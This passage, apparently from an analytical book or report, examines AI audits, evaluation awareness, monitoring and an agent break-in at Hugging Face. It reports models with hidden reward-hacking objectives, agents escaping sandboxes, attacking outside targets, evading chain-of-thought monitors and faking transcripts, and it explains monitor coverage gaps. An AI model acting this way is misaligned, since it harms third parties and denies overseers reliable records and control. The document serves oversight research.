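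This small share of the activity has a large influence on some tasks. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's full pattern for a concept into a part that the lens could express in words and a remainder. The first part typically contained only 6 to 7% of the variation. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and replaced one part of its pattern with the corresponding part for another sport. The substitute was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they replaced the part that the lens could express, compared with 5% when they replaced the remainder.

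The lens's patterns hardly matter on other tasks. While the model was reading a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name an author who wrote in the passage's language, the model then answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. Suppressing the ten strongest word patterns in most of the relevant layers reduced the model's accuracy to almost zero on questions like the one about the spider, but barely affected it on multiple-choice questions.

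Another experiment tested whether the lens can miss something the model is keeping track of. The researchers gave the model text whose lines were all about the same width. When the model continued the text, it started new lines in roughly the right places, so it must have been keeping track of the width, but the lens listed no numbers. When they asked how long a line was, the model answered "46", and numbers appeared in the lens at 20 positions. Across 11 passages, numbers were almost completely absent while the model was only continuing the text, so an observer who concluded from the lens that it wasn't counting would have been wrong nearly every time.

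Gurnee and colleagues therefore don't claim that all strategic or harmful reasoning shows up in the lens. They suggest a model might carry out well-practised misbehaviour automatically, the way it handles line breaks. They also can't predict which tasks will involve these patterns.

The words that appear can be ambiguous. The lens can show only concepts that have a single token in the vocabulary, and it doesn't show how those concepts relate to one another. The word "fake" appeared when Claude Opus 4.5 was reading search results that an auditor had invented, and also when Claude Opus 4.6, after failing to find a bug in some code, decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. An auditor who saw only that word couldn't tell whether the model had noticed a deception or was planning one.

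### The case against relying on these tools

The developers of these tools accept much of the criticism of them. The window probe missed 42% of the attacks written as stories. McDougall and colleagues list as open problems how much autoencoders miss and how much that matters in practice. The lens leaves out at least 90% of the variation in the activations. A critic can add that all of these results come from problems the researchers already knew how to look for, whereas an auditor of a powerful system may face one that nobody has thought of. More data wouldn't necessarily help the auditor, since Jonas and Kording had a complete recording of the 6502 and still couldn't explain how it worked.

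This is a strong argument against using such tools to certify that a model has no dangerous tendencies. It is weaker when the auditor is looking for a specific flaw, because the share of the model's activity that a tool covers then matters less than how often the tool misses that flaw. She can't measure the miss rate on the model she is auditing, because she doesn't know whether it has the flaw, but she can measure it on models in which someone has deliberately planted the flaw.

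### Searching for a planted flaw

Marks and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden objective. The model learned that the systems that score AI answers during training have certain biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. It also learned to exploit these biases in its own answers without telling the user. The team then tested whether groups of auditors with black-box or white-box access to the model could discover the objective.

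Gurnee and colleagues later applied the Jacobian lens to this model and to a version without the flaw. Some prompts touched on one of the biases, such as a request for a banana bread recipe. Others asked the model about itself or had nothing to do with the flaw, such as "What is 17 times 23?" The researchers checked whether "reward" or "bias" was among the lens's top 25 words at the start of each response. These words appeared consistently for all three kinds of prompt in the flawed model and never in the other. With an older method, which doesn't correct for differences between layers, neither word appeared in the flawed model.

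On this narrow question, the lens clearly separated the two models, even on prompts where the flawed model's answers showed no sign of the flaw. But the researchers knew which two words to look for. Most of the other words near the top were ordinary ones such as "assistant" and "chat", so an auditor who didn't know them might have overlooked "reward". Comparing the model with a clean version, as the researchers did, would make the word easier to notice, but an auditor of a real system may have only an earlier version, which could already contain the flaw.

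The researchers also tested a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On ordinary coding requests, the lens detected words such as "fake" and "secretly" in the model's activations at the start of its responses, but hardly ever in those of a clean version. On requests that didn't involve code, the lens showed no sign of the problem, so an auditor who tested the model only in general conversation would have missed it. The words had also appeared earlier in training, when the model had read documents about cheating but hadn't yet practised it, so a positive result may partly reflect what a model has read.

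Two successes out of two are encouraging, but too few to show much about how often the lens would fail. Even if these two flaws were a random sample of all the flaws of interest, a lens that missed 78% of them would still have about a 5% chance of finding both. Testing more prompts on the same two models doesn't help much, because each model still has the same flaw. An auditor would need to find 59 planted flaws in a row, each in a separately trained model, to be 95% confident that the method misses fewer than 5%.

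The planted flaws also have to resemble the real ones. In both of these models, training had made the concepts of reward or cheating prominent. A tendency that developed gradually, without any text describing it, might leave a fainter trace, or none that corresponds to a word. An auditor can learn more when a tool finds nothing if she has also tested it on planted flaws of that kind, but she has to be able to imagine them well enough to train them into a model.

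## A language model that is changed by being watched

A tracer can hide a lost update because it slows one thread more than another. A language model mostly avoids this problem, since its next token doesn't depend on how long the last one took. But an observer can change a model's behaviour by asking it to explain itself or by putting it in a situation that looks like a test. A developer can also change the model permanently by training it on what a monitor reports.

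### Copying the activations

Activation probes and sparse autoencoders monitor a model by working on copies of its activations. If one layer outputs a list of numbers *h*, the next layer computes its own function of *h*, and the monitor separately computes a different one. The monitor's result never goes back into the model, so the model is mathematically the same function with or without the monitor, however large the monitor is.

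In practice, the monitor still uses memory and computing time. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the attack on Hugging Face. Its activation classifiers now inspect every token its models sample in work involving tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning they can read. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The investigators probably use most of this, since simple probes need so little computing power.

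The extra work of running a probe could change how a server groups requests into batches, and the resulting rounding differences might occasionally alter a token. A change in the number of other customers could do the same. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of whether attaching a probe changes a model's answers. A simple experiment would be to run the same prompts with the probe on and off, using GPU routines that always add in the same order, and compare the tokens. Any difference would suggest a mistake in how the engineers attached the probe.

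If observing a model slows it down, the delay could matter for an agent that interacts with the outside world in real time, because the agent might miss a deadline. Tracers cause the same problem in ordinary software.

### Asking for an explanation

An auditor who adds "explain your working" to a prompt changes the model's input, and the working the model then writes feeds into its answer. She therefore observes a different computation from the one the model would have run without the request.

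In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues at Google gave models school mathematics problems, preceded by a few solved examples. When the examples contained only answers, a model with 540 billion parameters solved about 18% of the problems. When the examples also showed the working, the model wrote out its own working and solved about 57%.

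Wei and colleagues also tried examples that gave the steps after the answer, or replaced them with a row of dots. Neither did much better than examples with only answers. The steps therefore helped because of what they contained, not just because the model wrote more tokens, and only when they came before the answer.

Current models depend less on written steps. According to OpenAI, Astra can do some tasks that require an immediate number, which leaves no room for written steps in the answer. Asking for an explanation on such a task may change the answer very little, but the explanation may also have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

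An auditor can avoid disturbing the original conversation by questioning a copy. She saves the transcript and puts her question to a second run that starts from the saved text, while the original continues. Moore's experimenter could do the same with a second copy of the machine. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that asking a model follow-up questions and reading the reasoning it writes in response can make it easier to monitor. A follow-up question can't affect the earlier answer, but the reply may still be wrong, since models sometimes invent reasons for what they have written.

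A developer may also ask for more reasoning from the start to make monitoring easier. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. It calls the extra computation a "monitorability tax". A developer who accepts this tax replaces one computation with another that people can read more easily. This is reasonable as long as customers use the more readable version too.

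### Mentioning the monitor

Telling a model that someone will read its reasoning can change the reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study, published in March 2026, that tested whether more than 13 models could follow instructions about how to write their chains of thought. Most succeeded less than 10% of the time. Telling them about a monitor raised their success by up to four percentage points, and telling them that they were in an evaluation generally had a larger effect.

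OpenAI found a stronger reaction in Astra. In one test, just telling Astra that a monitor would read its chain of thought could lead it to write disproportionately little, and it occasionally evaded monitors that read only its chain of thought. OpenAI saw no such attempts from Astra's predecessor, Sol.

A sentence about monitoring in the prompt causes the change here, and it would presumably have had the same effect with no monitor running. An unmentioned monitor gives the model nothing specific to react to, though the model may still expect one because it could have learned from its training text that developers monitor their models.

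### Recognising a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers usually measure it by counting how often the model mentions a test in its chain of thought, so these counts leave out any recognition the model doesn't write down.

In September 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. The 2026 figures are higher, although they come from different tests. OpenAI published the results of Apollo's pre-release tests of Astra. At the second-highest level of reasoning effort, Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest level, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that, because evaluation awareness was so high and it had only three days for its tests, low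 rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

Apollo's scenarios gave models opportunities for deception or sabotage, and models may find such scenarios suspicious. OpenAI also ran a test based on ordinary work, using 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to AI agents. Astra and Sol each continued the tasks from the same point, while another model simulated the software tools' responses. Astra showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these runs and Sol in 2.8%.

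None of these figures shows that the models behaved differently because they recognised a test. A model may notice the test and do what it would have done anyway. It may also behave worse because it concludes that nothing real is at stake. UK AISI faced this problem when it tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises. Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment, and it often noted in its chain of thought that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks such targets only when it has correctly identified a simulation, the tests are much weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world.

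AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the results. It also warned that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their assigned tasks. A model that readily suspects it is being tested can therefore be dangerous in real use.

### Separating recognition from its effects

One way to look for an effect is to read the chain of thought. OpenAI calls it *oversight gaming* when a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it, then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. An automated monitor reads the chain of thought and judges whether the reasoning seems to have led to the behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that this judgement is an interpretation of the text and doesn't establish that the reasoning caused the behaviour. On this measure, Astra did better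 than Sol in some tests and worse in others.

Another approach is to leave out the runs in which the model mentioned a test. In the simulated coding work, OpenAI's monitor flagged 73 serious cases of misaligned behaviour by Sol and 34 by Astra, a reduction of 53%. On tasks where neither model's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness, the reduction was about 57%. Suspicion that the models wrote down therefore doesn't explain Astra's better record. Unwritten suspicion might, but this test was hard to recognise. When OpenAI asked Sol to tell Astra's simulated runs from the originals, Sol mistook the simulation for the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

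Researchers with white-box access can intervene directly, with the method that Lindsey used to inject concepts. Here the pattern, *v*, is one that distinguishes test-like situations from ordinary ones, and λ sets its strength:

h′ = h + λv

A positive λ makes the model's internal state more test-like, and a negative λ makes it less so. Researchers call this *steering*, and unlike probing, it deliberately changes the computation.

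Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 out of 1,000 test runs. If the number rises to 50 after researchers use steering to suppress the model's evaluation awareness, that awareness was probably preventing about 40 cases. If the number stays at 10, recognising the test probably made no difference to that behaviour. Both conclusions assume that the steering suppressed the awareness and changed nothing else that affects the misbehaviour.

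*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) provides some support for the first assumption. The study steered models from the Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 families at various layers, with λ between −1 and 1, and used a judge to score how much each model expressed awareness of being tested. Steering towards the test-like side raised the scores, though the amount varied by model. It had some effect even on the base models, which hadn't been trained to follow instructions. The internal pattern can therefore cause a model to write about being tested, but the study cautions that a model can also have the pattern without writing about it.

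### What changes when researchers suppress the pattern

Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being evaluated. According to the result quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the model's system card, this modestly increased some forms of misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set up the system. It had limited effects on Anthropic's other tests.

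A later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, responded in much the same way, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of that model's system card. It cooperated more with misuse, but its deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even with steering, it misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without it.

Anthropic offers two explanations for the Opus 4.6 result. The model may behave better when it classifies a situation as a test, in which case the tests underestimate how often it would help with misuse in practice. Or checking for a test may be part of how the model detects suspicious requests. Suppressing the pattern would then remove a safeguard that also works with real users, and the ordinary test results would be accurate.

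Mowshowitz remarks that it shouldn't be very difficult to find out which explanation is right. One possible experiment is to suppress the pattern while the model handles misuse attempts from real users. If the model becomes more cooperative there too, the pattern was helping it resist misuse outside tests, which supports the second explanation. If nothing changes, the first is more likely.

The steering may also have been incomplete. According to Mowshowitz, it reduced how often Opus 4.6 mentioned a test but had much less effect on the model's unexpressed awareness of being tested. If so, full suppression could change behaviour more than the modest amount observed.

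Steering may also change more than the researchers intend. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) steered an open model, GPT-OSS-20b, with patterns related to scheming and with patterns related to sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Both kinds of steering raised evaluation awareness by similar amounts. Models given extra training in sycophancy also seemed better at noticing signs of a test. A model that often notices tests may just be attentive to what people expect of it. If these traits are linked, suppressing one may weaken the other, and a researcher could wrongly attribute the change in behaviour to evaluation awareness alone. Adding an unrelated pattern of the same strength would at least show how much of the change comes from disturbing the model in general.

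Suppressing a model's evaluation awareness does not always reveal hidden behavior. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) did this to two models to see whether they had been concealing a preference for their own survival. Their self-preservation scores should have risen if they had, but neither score did. The study couldn't steer Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the highest rate of evaluation awareness in the sample (42.6%) and a low self-preservation score (12.7%). That low score may reflect a real lack of bias, or the model may have behaved well because it noticed the test. An auditor with only black-box access has the same uncertainty about every model she tests.

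### Training on a monitor's verdicts

Using a monitor's results to train a model can change the model so that the monitor detects less, whether or not the model's behavior improves. Ellen made a similar point about inspectors in general.

After a model is trained on a monitor's verdicts, the number of alarms is hard to interpret. Suppose a model cheats in 100 training episodes and the monitor catches 80 of them. After the model is trained on those verdicts, the monitor raises only 8 alarms in the same number of episodes. The model may now cheat only 10 times, with the monitor still catching 80% of cases, or it may have hardly improved and cheat 80 times, with the monitor catching only 10%.

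OpenAI published guidelines on this in September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. They concern *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Automated graders, often language models themselves, give many of the scores. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under the guidelines, these graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. Developers should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress when this happens too often.

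Graders are excluded because a chain of thought is more useful to a monitor if nobody has rewarded the model for making it look good. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* points out that written reasoning may contain information that training discourages a model from showing in its outputs, such as an intention to misbehave.

Developers have had trouble keeping to the rule that graders shouldn't see chains of thought during training. OpenAI discovered that graders accidentally had access to them during some of its recent models' training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examined OpenAI's evidence that this hadn't damaged monitorability, and mostly agreed with its analysis. The review adds that Anthropic had exposed the reasoning of some of its models to graders in 8% of training episodes.

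Excluding the graders doesn't guarantee that the reasoning stays readable. OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant pressure of this kind acted directly on Astra's chain of thought, yet Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning. In the models the March study examined, reinforcement learning had reduced this control more than tenfold. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (November 2026) concludes that reinforcement learning and training data written by other models can both increase this control. OpenAI describes it as an imperfect proxy for monitorability, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

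### The case for acting on what a monitor finds

A developer who never uses a monitor's findings in training may knowingly release a model that cheats. Blocking bad actions as they happen doesn't remove the model's tendency to take them, and some will get past the block. OpenAI considers the model's own alignment its main protection in large deployments and monitoring an extra layer. It also uses monitoring to find ways to improve alignment.

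This argument is strongest for verdicts based on what a model did. If a grader checks whether a file still exists, the model can pass most reliably by not deleting the file, but if the grader checks the model's reasons, the model can pass by giving different ones. OpenAI's guidelines fit this distinction fairly well. They recommend that developers penalise models for exploiting their test environments but keep the chain of thought away from the graders. A developer can also use a monitor's findings to fix the task that rewarded cheating, without scoring the reasoning that revealed the problem.

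Graders that judge actions can miss things too, so a developer needs a way to check whether detection has become worse. It could reserve one monitor that never influences training and test it on episodes where the right answer is known. In the example with 8 alarms, this test would show whether the monitor still catches 80% of cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment.

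### The source of the disturbance

Of these effects, only the small changes in speed and rounding come from reading a model's state. Asking for an explanation changes the computation because the auditor gives the model new input, as Moore's experimenter did with her machine. Evaluation awareness comes from clues in the situation, which a model can detect even when nobody is reading its activations. The changes during training come from how the developer uses the monitor's verdicts, and they wouldn't happen if the developer only recorded the verdicts.

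Yampolskiy's comparison with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle therefore doesn't fit the copying of activations. His advice to stop a system from learning to assess it fits better, but a developer can get much of the benefit just by keeping the monitor's results out of the model's prompts and training.

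## AI agents in a laboratory and the people who audit them

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a given flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The models worked as *agents*, planning their own steps and carrying them out with software tools. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. Some found a way to exchange messages and get online, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

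The agents left a detailed record. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. The three spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices.

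Many of the agents on the board had impossible tasks, because nobody could exploit the flaw they had to use. They soon worked out what their flags must be without doing the tasks. But their instructions said only the intended method would count, and they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test never made that check, so the agents were reacting to monitoring that never happened, much as a model can react to a sentence about monitoring in its prompt.

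### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report state that the company's staff or security tools detected something four times.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet | No wider response |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity | Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and a message board, and advised that the run could continue |
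| 5 July | A shared software store failed under the agents' traffic, and staff found signs of a break-in | OpenAI rebuilt the store, which erased the board, and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity involving access rights | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected them with Hugging Face the next day |

The agents set up a new board on 8 July and first extracted data from Hugging Face early on 11 July, so the alert that led to their discovery came eight days late. It was also partly luck, because the agents had turned to OpenAI's own systems by then and their activity there set it off. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

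Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) sums up the technical report by saying that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The clearest failure to act followed the alert of 27 June. The tool worked, and the staff on duty correctly identified both the test and the message board, but they decided that what they had found was no reason to stop. When the next alert came eight days later, the leaders in charge of the response didn't know about the board or what it meant.

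More data or faster reading would hardly have helped on 27 June, because the staff did not understand the data they already had. Their failure was partly excusable. A test of hacking ability produces suspicious network activity by design, so an alert from one is weak evidence that anything is wrong.

### Where the monitors were running

OpenAI also had automated monitors that read chains of thought, the kind of monitor that did best in its tests of Astra. IT Brief UK reports that in standard internal coding work the monitor sees the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning and the results from its tools, and that less than 0.1% of traffic is outside its coverage. In its account of the incident, OpenAI says more vaguely that it monitored "a significant majority" of internal coding and many of its main training runs. Neither figure applies to ExploitGym, because the monitors "did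 not run on the evaluations in this incident."

This was a gap in coverage, and a nearly perfect figure for another kind of work could easily have hidden it. According to the technical report, monitoring had focused on internal coding rather than research.

OpenAI switched off some protections because it wanted to measure what the models could do, and a classifier that blocks risky actions would have lowered their scores. But a monitor that only reads, and that the model isn't told about, wouldn't have affected the results, so OpenAI could have had an alarm during the same test.

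OpenAI says that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One of them described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and continued. But OpenAI had used what it learned from its investigation to improve its monitoring techniques for this kind of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, OpenAI has partly shown that it can detect something it has already seen. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate, and a monitor that flagged every hacking test would have caught this one too.

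Wijk and colleagues didn't check the claim, because OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to leave the effectiveness of safeguards out of the investigation. The investigation also excluded the events of May. The public explanation of why no alarm came in time therefore comes from OpenAI and advisers it engaged, such as the security company CrowdStrike.

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they have to pause the work. An hour's delay would have been short enough in July, when about 60 hours passed between the first message on the new board and the first data taken from Hugging Face, but it would be too long for an agent that can do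 its damage with one command.

### Reading 70,000 messages

Once OpenAI knew where to look, the difficulty was the amount of material. Reading 70,000 messages and files at 30 seconds each would take one person 583 hours, or more than 14 working weeks. The three investigators would have needed almost five weeks even if they shared the work, and they had six days. Thirty seconds is also optimistic, because about 6,000 of the items were files and the agents wrote many of the messages in a clipped code that is hard to follow out of context.

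The transcripts were much longer. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 of them, often many millions of tokens each. If the average is 2 million, someone who reads 5 tokens a second, an ordinary pace for prose, would need 111 hours to read one transcript. Reading the whole set would take 72 years at 2,000 working hours a year.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. By the investigators' last visit, OpenAI let them process 400 million tokens a minute, enough to finish those 72 years of reading in six and a half minutes. They used about $400,000 in free computing credits. The part of the software store that held the board contained about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million made up the messages and files. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages about the messages, files and transcripts. The published report is 91 pages long, according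 to Fortune (2026).

People mostly read the later stages, so they depended on software to choose what to keep. Wijk and colleagues call their analysis agents "often-unreliable" and report that one overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent in the attack had used innocent-sounding labels to disguise a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and the analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have made it sound too worrying.

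GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, and accounted for about 5% of the agents. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. Yampolskiy's worry that a capable monitor would itself need monitoring was a practical problem here. The investigators add that they couldn't have done the investigation in the time they had without AI help.

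### Checking for gaps in the record

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To check how much of the record these covered, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board. Fifteen concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the senders of only three of these in their transcripts. A more thorough search by OpenAI found six. Most of the activity was therefore in transcripts the investigators hadn't seen.

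OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected for any contact with the board. When the investigators repeated the test, they concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. The test requires two separate records of the same events, in this case the board and the transcripts, so that auditors can use each to find gaps in the other.

Some of the transcripts were also partly false. The agents had found a way to make a transcript show one result while the computer did something else, and about 7% of the agents used it. An automated search found this in 96 transcripts but missed several cases the investigators already knew about. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests aimed at a scorer the agents imagined, rather than at people. The investigators might have missed more skilful tampering, so even a complete transcript is reliable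 only if the agent can't alter it.

### Monitoring 30,000 agents

A monitor has to keep up with the agents as they work, while an investigator can come back later. Suppose a developer runs 30,000 agents at once, the same order of magnitude as in the ExploitGym tests. If each writes 50 tokens a second, they produce 1.5 million tokens a second in total. If a person reads 5 tokens a second, it would take 300,000 people to read along at any given moment, and about 1.3 million employees working 40 hours a week to do so around the clock.

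The channel can easily carry the agents' text. At 17 bits a token, a day's text takes up about 275 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. The data rate wasn't the limit in the Hugging Face incident either. OpenAI had stored nearly everything the agents wrote, but nobody read it in time.

Developers close the gap with *triage*, in which software reads everything and passes on only what looks suspicious. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's coding monitor works this way. For example, suppose the 30,000 agents finish 300,000 tasks a day:

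1. An automated monitor reads all of them and flags 0.5%, or 1,500.
2. A slower and more careful monitor looks at those and dismisses nine out of ten, which leaves 150.
3. People spend 20 minutes on each of the 150. That takes 50 hours, a day's work for six or seven reviewers.

Six or seven people can then do work that would otherwise take more than a million. But if each of the two monitors catches 90% of the real cases it sees, only 81% of real cases reach a person. Developers have published little about how often the monitors in their own laboratories miss real cases. Error rates for activation probes come from test sets, and the 96 transcripts above came from a search after the event, so neither gives the miss rate of a live monitor.

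What a monitor can detect also depends on how much it sees at once. IT Brief UK describes a coding agent at OpenAI that split suspicious work into small steps, none of which looked obviously wrong. A monitor that reads the whole conversation is more likely to catch this than one that judges each step separately. An attack by 700 agents raises the same problem on a larger scale, because one agent's transcript may show nothing worse than an answer to another agent's question. To recognise the attack from transcripts like this, a monitor would have to compare many of them or read the messages the agents send each other.

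A random sample would usually miss a single harmful act, as it would with Dapper, but many agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If they were 700 out of 30,000, a random sample of 200 transcripts had a 99% chance of including at least one of theirs. Reading the board would have been even easier. On the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of its messages and files concerned the attack, so anyone who opened five at random had a 99% chance of seeing at least one of these. A day earlier, most of the messages were about ways to trick the scorer, which should also have been reason enough to stop the test. One employee could have checked the board in a few minutes, so OpenAI had enough people to do this before the attack was discovered but gave it too little attention.

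### The demand for access

"Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls for white-box access and for "outside-the-box" access, such as a developer's documents and test results. The Hugging Face incident gives more support to the second request. An auditor could have studied the model's weights for months without learning that OpenAI's monitors skipped a whole category of tests, but she would have found out much sooner by asking an employee which work the monitors covered.

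*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), which Casper co-wrote, takes up this second request. In an *embedded assessment*, independent evaluators get access much like an employee's to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in the developer's offices. Inspectors of banks, nuclear plants and meat producers already work on site.

Developers have reasons to hesitate before hosting evaluators, who may overhear conversations or pick up methods that a competitor would pay for. Evaluators may also find something embarrassing, and a court could force its disclosure, as when a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. As long as assessments are voluntary, only the companies that agree to them run these risks. Supporting the evaluators also takes staff time.

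Charnock and colleagues reply that working on site can be safer than working remotely, because the developer doesn't have to send passwords and sensitive data over the internet. The developer can issue its own computers, escort visitors and inspect what they take away. It can also bar evaluators from joining a competitor for a while, much as some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. They say developers will largely have to accept the risk of embarrassing findings, since the purpose of an evaluation is to find problems.

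The paper suggests that a contract could let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. This would weaken the whole arrangement, because if companies used such clauses, the public would see mainly the favourable reports and couldn't tell how many others there had been.

### Two assessments and a proposal

The first embedded assessment took place at Anthropic in March 2026. METR (2026) reports that one of its employees, David Rein, spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents. Anthropic gave him substantial access and made staff available for questions. He found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. METR adds that none of them severely undermines the main claims in Anthropic's risk report.

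In one of the gaps that Charnock and colleagues describe, changing a single setting made Anthropic's system misclassify an agent's traffic, so monitors became much less likely to examine it. METR called this "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is a failure of coverage, like the one at OpenAI, but it is harder to spot because a developer that calculates coverage from traffic it believes it has classified correctly would see no change in the figure.

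One person working for three weeks on part of the system found several such problems, which suggests there are more. The exercise also produced recordings of agents carrying out hidden attacks, which a developer could use, like planted flaws, to measure the missing error rates.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was an outside review of the risks from agents working inside AI companies, and OpenAI took part along with Anthropic, Google and Meta. Four months later, in July, OpenAI's monitors still didn't cover ExploitGym.

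The table compares the two embedded assessments with what Charnock and colleagues propose.

| | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | One | Three | Teams with all the necessary expertise |
| Time on site | Three weeks | Six days | Continuous |
| Subject | Part of the monitoring and security systems | Agents' behaviour in one incident | Monitoring, security controls and the alignment of models |
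| Access | Substantial access to relevant systems and staff | Transcripts and messages on request, and conversations with nine researchers | The same as employees who do similar work |

The investigators at OpenAI couldn't run the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had locked it away. They had its text but not its weights, so they couldn't recompute its activations or restart it from a saved point to see what it would have done under other conditions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.

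The public saw less than the investigators did. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version. Wijk and colleagues say the report omits nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment beyond the computing credits. But they admit that, while drafting the report, some of their judgement calls were affected by the thought that a harsh one might discourage companies from inviting investigators again.

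The proposal is meant to reduce that pressure. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter and keep editorial control, and the developer could remove only narrowly defined sensitive information. If the developer left a serious problem unsolved, the evaluators would take it to the board or another oversight body. The evaluators would also check whether monitors cover the activity that matters and reliably flag harmful behaviour, and whether the right people review the flags. OpenAI failed on review on 27 June, when staff saw the message board and let the test continue, and it would have failed on coverage in July. An evaluator in the building might have noticed both problems, but could only have urged OpenAI to act on them.

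In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on a continuing basis, whatever its competitors did. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. By early October, neither company appeared to have published terms for such access or a first report based on it, so it isn't yet clear whether the evaluators will get more access than METR had in March.
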